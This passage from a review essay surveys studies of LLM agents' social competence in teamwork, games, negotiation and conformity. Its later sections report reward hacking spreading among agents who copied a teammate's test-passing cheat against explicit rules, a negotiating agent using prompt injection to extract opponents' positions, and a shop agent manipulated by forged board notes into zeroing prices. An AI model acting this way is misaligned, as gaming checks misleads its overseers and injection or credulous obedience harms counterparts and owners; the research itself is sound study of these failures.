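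Giving way in the negotiations was less clearly a failure. The model's instructions were to find the deal worth most to both sides together. In one task about dividing camping supplies, Opus proposed the best split, worth 39 points, but accepted one worth 37 when the other side threatened to leave. The flagship models fully met the criteria in only 14% of such runs, yet their deals earned 95% of the possible joint points. An agent that can't tell whether a threat is a bluff might reasonably give up two points to avoid losing the deal.

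### Why the studies disagree about capability

Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between teamwork scores and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability, across 17 models. General capability therefore accounted for about 85% of the variation in the teamwork scores. It accounted for almost none of the variation in scores in the study by Yadav and colleagues.

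The small sample could explain much of the difference. A correlation of 0.16 among eight models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The models' range of capability also matters. Wu and colleagues tested models that scored from 12 to 58 on the index. Among the six most capable, which all scored between 52 and 58, the correlation between index score and teamwork was about −0.5. Testing only those six could have led someone to conclude that capability makes models worse teammates, but six models are too few to show that.

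The choice of capability measure accounts for some of the gap. When Wu and colleagues used the successor to the Chatbot Arena ratings, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.76. The two studies also had no models in common. Yadav and colleagues tested mostly models from 2025, while 14 of the 19 models in the benchmark came out in September or October 2026. Developers may have trained the newer models more for teamwork.

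The tasks also differed. In the imaginary company, all ten agents ran on the same model, so they were likely to share its bad habits. If two o3 agents each refuse to send anything until they get something in return, both wait. The benchmark gives every model the same partners, so a model's habits can't compound in this way. It also averages over eight areas of teamwork, while the company mainly tested whether agents ask and answer.

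In the negotiation tasks, the link between capability and teamwork depended on the scoring rule. The correlation was −0.34 under the benchmark's own rule, which gives half marks for holding firm without reaching the best deal, and 0.52 when the score was the value of the deal to both sides. Counting only the tasks that a model solved alone does not explain the disagreement, because this removes failures that come from a lack of general skill and so should weaken the link.

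A much more capable model is likely to be a better teammate, but small differences in capability are a poor guide to teamwork. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were less than a point apart on the index and 11 points apart in teamwork. Giving a model more time to reason usually helped only a little, raising the scores of five of six models by 3 to 6 points and lowering the other's by 4. With more reasoning, models generally took the initiative more often, but they also conceded more in negotiations.

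### What predicts success in games

*Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) counts as social intelligence whatever helps an agent achieve its objectives among others, whereas the teamwork tests define in advance what a good teammate should do. Its approach was inspired by "Reward is enough". The study covered 928 games with two to five players, using eight models. Depending on the game, players formed coalitions to divide resources, agreed on a shared choice despite different preferences, harvested a common resource, fought to be the last survivor, or tried to pick the highest number that nobody else picked. In each round, players talked in pairs, privately predicted one another's actions, and then all acted at once.

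GPT-5 had the highest rating and Mistral Small the lowest. Mistral Small has 24 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that roughly measure a model's size. The other two models known to have 30 billion parameters or fewer also finished in the bottom half, so general ability seemed to help. But Mistral Small outscored GPT-5 about a quarter of the time. In games without conversation, the differences between models shrank considerably, which suggests that much of the stronger models' advantage came from how they communicated rather than only from better calculation.

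The researchers then asked which behaviour predicted the winner in each pair of players. The best predictors were:

- **influence**, or how much an agent's messages changed other agents' reasoning and decisions
- **transparency**, or how accurately others predicted what it would do
- **adaptability**, or how well it learned from earlier rounds.

Planning mattered less, as did theory of mind, measured by how accurately an agent predicted others' actions. Agents that were easily influenced tended to do worse. Assertiveness helped in some games and hurt in others. A statistical model that used only the agents' overall ratings predicted the winner with a score of 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that used their behaviour scored 0.75, or 0.82 when the weight on each behaviour could vary by game.

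These results fit Gauthier's and Frank's view that an agent can benefit from being easy to read. But they are correlations, and Shoresh and colleagues measured behaviour in the same games whose winners they predicted. Changing other players' decisions is also close to what winning requires in a game about forming coalitions. A language model scored influence, planning and adaptability from 0 to 3, and a second judge gave exactly the same score only 54% of the time. Prediction may still be useful despite the weak result for theory of mind, because a skill that all the players have to a similar degree can't explain which of them wins.

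*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) used only games whose rules determine who wins, so it needed no judges. Ten models, most with 32 billion parameters or fewer, played 22 games that involved bargaining, bluffing, hidden roles and alliances. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o did best overall, but no model was best in every game. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but first in three games.

One of these was Sheriff of Nottingham, a game in which a sheriff inspects merchants' bags for contraband and merchants can offer bribes. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-5-mini. Taking a bribe earned the sheriff more gold on average than inspecting the bag (3.96 compared with 3.16), but it let a smuggler gain about 5 gold more than the sheriff did. Since the player with the most gold wins, the more capable models were helping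 their rivals more than themselves when they took these bribes.

The link with general ability also depended on the kind of game. In games with hidden roles, the models' rankings had correlations of about 0.75 to 0.9 with their rankings on tests of general knowledge and theory of mind. In economic games, the correlation with general knowledge was close to zero, but He and colleagues had only two competitive games of that kind and warn that the ranking is unreliable.

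Even the best models made mistakes that a beginner might avoid. In Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word, and they have to find the one who doesn't, the Chameleon, without giving the word away. GPT-5-mini never used the word as its clue, but in 70% of its games it named the word in the discussion afterwards. In one game, after clues such as "scrum" and "ruck", a player pointed out that the clues all suggested rugby. A caught Chameleon could still win by guessing the word, and did so in 63% of games in which someone had named it, compared with 15% otherwise.

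Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Arena*, make the strongest claim that social and general ability are separate. They had 15 models play characters in written social scenes and had trained judges choose the better of two replies. They conclude that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal to problem-solving abilities", because some models with similar results in science and coding received very different ratings. But three small models ranked at the bottom, which suggests that general ability still matters. The judges criticised the characters' behaviour more than their understanding of others, so the models in this study often understood a situation better than they handled it.

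### Seeing a partner or predicting it

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested which information about a partner helps when a robot and a simulated person tidy a simulated home together. Separate copies of a language model controlled the two agents, which could not send each other messages. The study varied whether agents in the same room could see each other's actions, whether they automatically shared what they knew about objects there, and whether each agent had to predict the other's next action before choosing its own. It tested every combination on 1,000 tasks with four models. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V3.2, which had the highest success rate.

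| Information about the partner | Success | Success when told to predict | Steps | Wasted effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 75.2% | 3,857 | 38.2% |
| Shared knowledge of objects | 82.2% | 75.6% | 2,951 | 34.8% |
| Sight of what the partner is doing | 83.6% | 78.4% | 3,112 | 28.1% |
| Both | 82.4% | 80.0% | 2,794 | 27.5% |

The table's figures for steps and wasted effort come from runs without prediction. Seeing the partner mainly prevented duplicated or unnecessary work, and sharing knowledge of objects mainly saved time. Neither had much effect on DeepSeek's success rate.

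Telling agents to predict the partner lowered success in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and information, by 2 to 7 points. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the agents committed too early, and sometimes left a job undone because they expected the partner to do it. Their predictions were often wrong, and even with complete knowledge of the home, the two Llama models misjudged the kind of action the partner would take next more than half the time. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the consistent direction of the effect is better evidence than any single difference.

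The result counts somewhat against the second position, but it mainly shows that a poor model of a partner can be worse than no model, as Mu and colleagues also found. Zhang and colleagues trained their agent with a prediction task, so it could correct its predictions, whereas the household agents had to act on their predictions without having practised making them.

General ability affected how well the agents used information about their partners. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded in 60.9% of tasks without this information, but in only 54.3% when it was given information about objects alone. It may not have realised that objects appeared in new places because its partner had moved them. When it could also see the partner, it succeeded in 62.3%. Stronger models mentioned their partners more often without being told to, in up to 39% of the robot's planning steps compared with 10%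 for the weakest. Instructions to predict the partner raised these rates to between 55% and 100%, but success usually fell.

### What the tests leave open about training

None of these studies trained a model to be better with others, so they can't settle whether social competence needs special design. The correlation of 0.92 could arise because general ability brings social competence with it, or because the companies that build the most capable models also train them more for long exchanges and teamwork. Wu and colleagues suspect that training explains why open-weight models lag so far behind, since their developers often train them on the outputs of stronger models, which can pass on a model's style more easily than its abilities.

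He and colleagues came closest to testing whether practice helps. They had a model play ten games against copies of itself, write a strategy guide from them, and read the guide before later games. A guide based on the same game raised GPT-5-mini's rating by an average of 51 points across three hidden-role games. Most of the gain came from Werewolves, where its win rate as a werewolf rose from 37% to 67%. Guides based on several games together, or only on other games, had no clear benefit. A guide written from the rules alone, without playing, lowered the model's rating by 157 points. Players followed its advice to cast test votes and see who reacted, which led them to vote for the wrong people as villagers and exposed them as werewolves.

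Reading a guide doesn't change the model itself, but reinforcement learning would. Wu and colleagues and He and colleagues both suggest using their tasks for this training, and Shoresh and colleagues plan to explore "social post-training". The reward would need to be chosen carefully, because in the negotiation tasks, rewarding an agent for holding firm would favour different behaviour from rewarding it for the value of the final deal. An agent trained only with scripted teammates might learn the scripts.

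A fairer test of the first position would give two copies of the same model equal amounts of further training. One copy would practise general problems such as mathematics and coding, and the other working with varied partners. Both would then face unfamiliar partners in new kinds of task. If the copy trained on general problems did as well as the other, that would support the view that social competence comes with general ability.

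## Does social sensitivity leave an agent exploited or misled?

In Wu and colleagues' teamwork benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 gave up the best deal when the other side threatened to leave, and it approved a forbidden request more often when more teammates supported the request. Such results suggest that paying attention to others lets them talk an agent out of its goal. In this section, success in bargaining means the payoff to the agent or its owner, and success in the conformity experiments means doing the task within the rules.

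The objection that social sensitivity leaves an agent open to exploitation mixes up skill and disposition. Skill at reading and influencing others should protect an agent, because it helps the agent tell a bluff from a real threat. A disposition to please or copy others can leave it exposed. When an agent accepts a single poor offer, it is hard to tell whether it lacked the skill to recognise a bluff or recognised the bluff and accepted anyway because it was too eager to please.

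### Haggling for other people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment from December 2025 in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled on the office messaging system, and the employees could not step in. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

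The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, a Haiku agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. An Opus agent asked $60 for the same ruby and got $65, because several buyers bid for it.

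The weaker agents seem to have lost money more from a lack of skill than from being too eager to please. If eagerness to please were the cause, instructions to bargain hard should have helped. Some owners gave such instructions, while others asked their agents to be nice. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that gap arose because their owners had named higher asking prices in the interview. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, a difference well within chance.

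But the experiment was too small to show that toughness is useless. The *p*-value for aggressive buyers (0.78) implies a margin of error of about $4 in either direction, so toughness could have saved a buyer as much as the better model did. The owners also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for toughness may have differed in other ways. Colleagues trading ping-pong balls and old bicycles also had little reason to exploit one another.

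Owners rarely noticed that a weaker agent had cost them money. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Complaints may therefore be a slow way for a company to learn that its agents are being exploited.

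### Knowing what the owner wants

An agent can also fail its owner without anyone exploiting it. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees at six of the company's offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent to swap the book for one they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared each ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance.

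Anthropic considers this accuracy surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. But if the books on offer are like the ones in the ranking, an agent that accepts a swap whenever it thinks its owner would prefer the new book will be wrong about 39% of the time, however firmly it bargains. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. The social competence they were missing was an understanding of their own owners. In Project Deal, one agent understood its owner's taste well enough to buy him a snowboard identical to one he already had, but not that he didn't need another.

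In the double auctions described earlier, traders who knew more about the other side's values overreached and missed deals. An agent that knows more about its owner does not face this risk, as long as it can keep the information private.

The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, which supports the view that skill matters more than manner. Yale researchers compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations, but the university's announcement, as reported in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026), names neither the models nor the winner.

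### Warm and dominant negotiators

A much larger competition tested a wider range of bargaining styles. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so only the instructions differed. Every agent negotiated with every other, for about 120,000 negotiations in all.

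One scenario was about the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The other two, a tenancy and a job offer, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For instance, a tenant who badly needs to move in early can offer a higher rent to a landlord who doesn't mind the date.

Another model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness). The table shows how these scores related to results in the scenarios with several issues.

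| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | More | No clear difference |
| Own points over all negotiations | More | No clear difference |
| Own points when there was a deal | Fewer | More |
| Joint value when there was a deal | No clear difference | Less |

Warmer agents also reached more deals over the chair. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* says that warmer agents achieved better outcomes in the competition. This is true of their total points in the scenarios with several issues, but not of their points per deal.

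Warm agents may have averaged fewer points per deal because they closed difficult negotiations that tough agents failed to close, not because they gave too much away. Suppose a failed negotiation scores nothing, and a tough agent closes five of ten negotiations at 60 points each, for a total of 300. A warm agent gets the same 60 points in those five and also closes three difficult negotiations at 30 points each. Its total is 390, but its average per deal is only about 49, even though it gave up no points that the tough agent won. Giving too much away would also lower the average, so a designer can't tell from the average alone which happened.

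Dominance had its own drawbacks. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they didn't reach more deals, and their total points were not clearly higher. They also left less in total for the two sides to share. The firm described in an earlier section did better by committing to a high output because its rival could see that it was bound, but an opponent has much less reason to believe a chatbot that calls its offer final.

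Warmth in this study was mostly a way of talking. Warm agents thanked the other side more often, used more positive language, and more often presented proposals as possibilities than as demands. An agent can do all of this purely to get a better deal. Vaccaro and colleagues compare warmth to the "niceness" of the best programs in Axelrod's tournament, but he called a program nice if it never defected first. Tit-for-tat was nice in this sense and still punished every defection.

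These results are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. The agents' ratings of one another correlated with ratings by people who negotiated with them (*r* = 0.54), which suggests that warmth might also work on humans. But a small model from 2024 may have been more easily swayed by warmth than current models are.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself showed no warmth and used prompt injection, hiding commands in ordinary messages so that the other agent would follow them. Its messages got opponents to reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then proposed something worse than it had revealed, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that. The opponents were too ready to comply, and they failed to consider that the sender wanted something from them.

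Other agents rated their experience of this trick among the worst in the competition. The agent with the best combined results instead followed instructions to prepare before each negotiation by setting limits, working out what the other side probably wanted and comparing strategies, and to keep this preparation private. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, the 99th for value created and the 97th for how its counterparts felt afterwards. This was only one agent, picked out because it won, but it shows that an agent can be well liked without being exploited.

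### The shop that gave away its stock

Anthropic also put an agent called Claudius, a modified version of Claude, in charge of a small office shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that mischievous employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The experiment went worse when the company later moved it to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal.

PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 journalists talked to Claudius there and twice persuaded it to cut all its prices to zero. The first time, they convinced it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they showed it forged board meeting notes that suspended the authority of its supervisor, another AI agent. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which it gave away. It ended more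 than $1,000 in debt.

The two price cuts may have had different causes. A shopkeeper whose job is to make money has no reason to adopt its customers' politics, so the first cut seems to have come from a disposition to please. The second came from a lack of skill, because Claudius should have asked who benefited from the forged notes and checked whether they were real. A purely goal-rational shopkeeper would also have cut its prices if it believed the board had ordered it to.

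Having the agent privately record what it believes before it answers could separate these explanations. If it writes that the notes are probably fake and then obeys them, better judgement of other people won't help. If it believes the notes, making it less agreeable won't help much.

One shop can show that this kind of failure happens, but not how often. Dozens of journalists were trying to break this one, which most shops don't face. There was also no second shop with a less obliging agent for comparison, so nobody knows how much money such an agent would have saved or how many ordinary customers it would have lost. A vending machine with fixed prices would have avoided these failures, but it couldn't have taken special orders.

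Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers some support for the view that agents have too little social competence. It reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to treat one another as lasting peers with their own goals. An agent that treats a message as an input without considering why someone sent it is easy to deceive.

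Real concern for others could create a different weakness. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models in seven settings to see whether they acted as if other models' welfare mattered for its own sake. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most concern, and it showed more when the other model expressed more distress. A dishonest agent could exploit this by faking distress, which is as easy for a program as promising to be honest. But Opus 4.8 also showed more concern when helping required less sacrifice, which would limit how much a dishonest agent could gain. Cassel and colleagues caution that they measured only behaviour that looked like concern, and can't easily tell what caused it.

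### A thousand agents with no reason to agree

The agents discussed so far gave in to someone who wanted something from them, but agents may also follow a group that wants nothing from them. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a test of this by the computational social scientist Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*. They used ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, earned nothing for agreeing, and were not told to follow the majority.

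Most models tended to pick the more popular option anyway, so a small lead could grow until the whole group agreed. De Marzo and colleagues found that every model followed the same mathematical law, and that only one number differed between them. They call this number the majority force. The same law appears in a physical model of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. In the standard version of that model, an agent picks option A with probability

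½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)]

where *m* is the share of agents on A minus the share on B, β is the majority force, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 60% of agents are on A, so *m* is 0.2. With β at 0.5, the next agent picks A with probability 0.55, which is less than 60%, so the lead tends to shrink. With β at 2, the probability is 0.69, and the lead tends to grow. The dividing line is at β = 1.

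Groups could also become too large to agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups, but they may not have been more inclined to conform. An agent has to work out which option is ahead before it can follow the majority, and that is harder with a list of 1,000 agents' choices than with 30.

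Conforming was not a mistake in this experiment, since neither option was better. In the corridor, the same habit would quickly get a fleet of robots onto the same side. But the agents changed their choices with nothing to gain, which suggests they were inclined to copy others rather than deliberately coordinating. They may also have guessed that anyone showing them a list of other people's choices wanted them to agree.

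De Marzo told Öz that groups of individually well-behaved agents can settle into harmful states purely through conformity. The experiment couldn't show this, because it had no harmful option. It also left out memory, rewards and private information. To test whether agents follow a group into doing something wrong, researchers need a task in which the agents know the right action.

### How one cheat becomes many

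Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used such a task. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, or it could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer.

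The study had 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which marked each piece of code as accepted or rejected. The cheating rate was 94% among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% among those who saw only honest work.

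That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The records came from real teammates working on the same problem, and if one agent cheats on a problem, others are likely to cheat on it too, even without seeing the record. Vaid therefore also planted records, changing one thing at a time. The table combines results for Luna from several of these experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
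|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| That statement and one accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, then a line saying an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Learning how acceptance worked was enough to raise cheating from 6% to 44%, so a large part of the effect had nothing to do with teammates. Honest code can't pass, and an agent that learns this has good reason to cheat if it cares mostly about getting its code accepted. In that sense, the agents pursued the wrong goal efficiently and gave too little weight to a rule they had been given.

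The teammate's cheat gave agents a working method and a sign that the method was acceptable, and both seem to matter. Agents copied less when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which supports the idea that they took acceptance as permission. But many copied even rejected cheats, which makes more sense if they were looking for any code that passed. Who had written the cheat made less difference. All 84 agents copied it when it was presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when the same code was presented as their own earlier attempt.

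This is evidence that the agents misjudged what the people in charge wanted, but only weak evidence that they have a general urge to imitate. The people who wrote the instructions had forbidden the cheat, but an automated check accepted it, and most agents went by the check. A note in the record that the test was known to be faulty roughly halved the share of agents that copied the cheat among those running on GPT-4.1 (86% without the note, 44% with it) and GPT-5.6 Terra (61% and 32%), but made less difference to Luna agents (95% and 81%).

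The habit carried over within a conversation but mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid then placed Luna agents in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours but not whether anyone had accepted it. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

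### Warnings spread too

Agents built to ignore their teammates for safety would also ignore good advice. In the networks, warnings from the honest agents kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%. In a team with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 when one teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 when two did. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect, so the agents didn't do whatever the chat suggested.

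Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when it contained an accepted one. Placement also mattered, because a note that an honest agent left in the record above its own code hardly reduced copying. Vaid recommends changing the system rather than the agents, so that it accepts code only after the code passes hidden tests and warnings reach the team before code is accepted.

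Some agents didn't need this help. In 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time, so an agent can read its teammates' work without copying their cheating. This may not hold in other settings. In another 2026 experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, also cited by Vaid, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.
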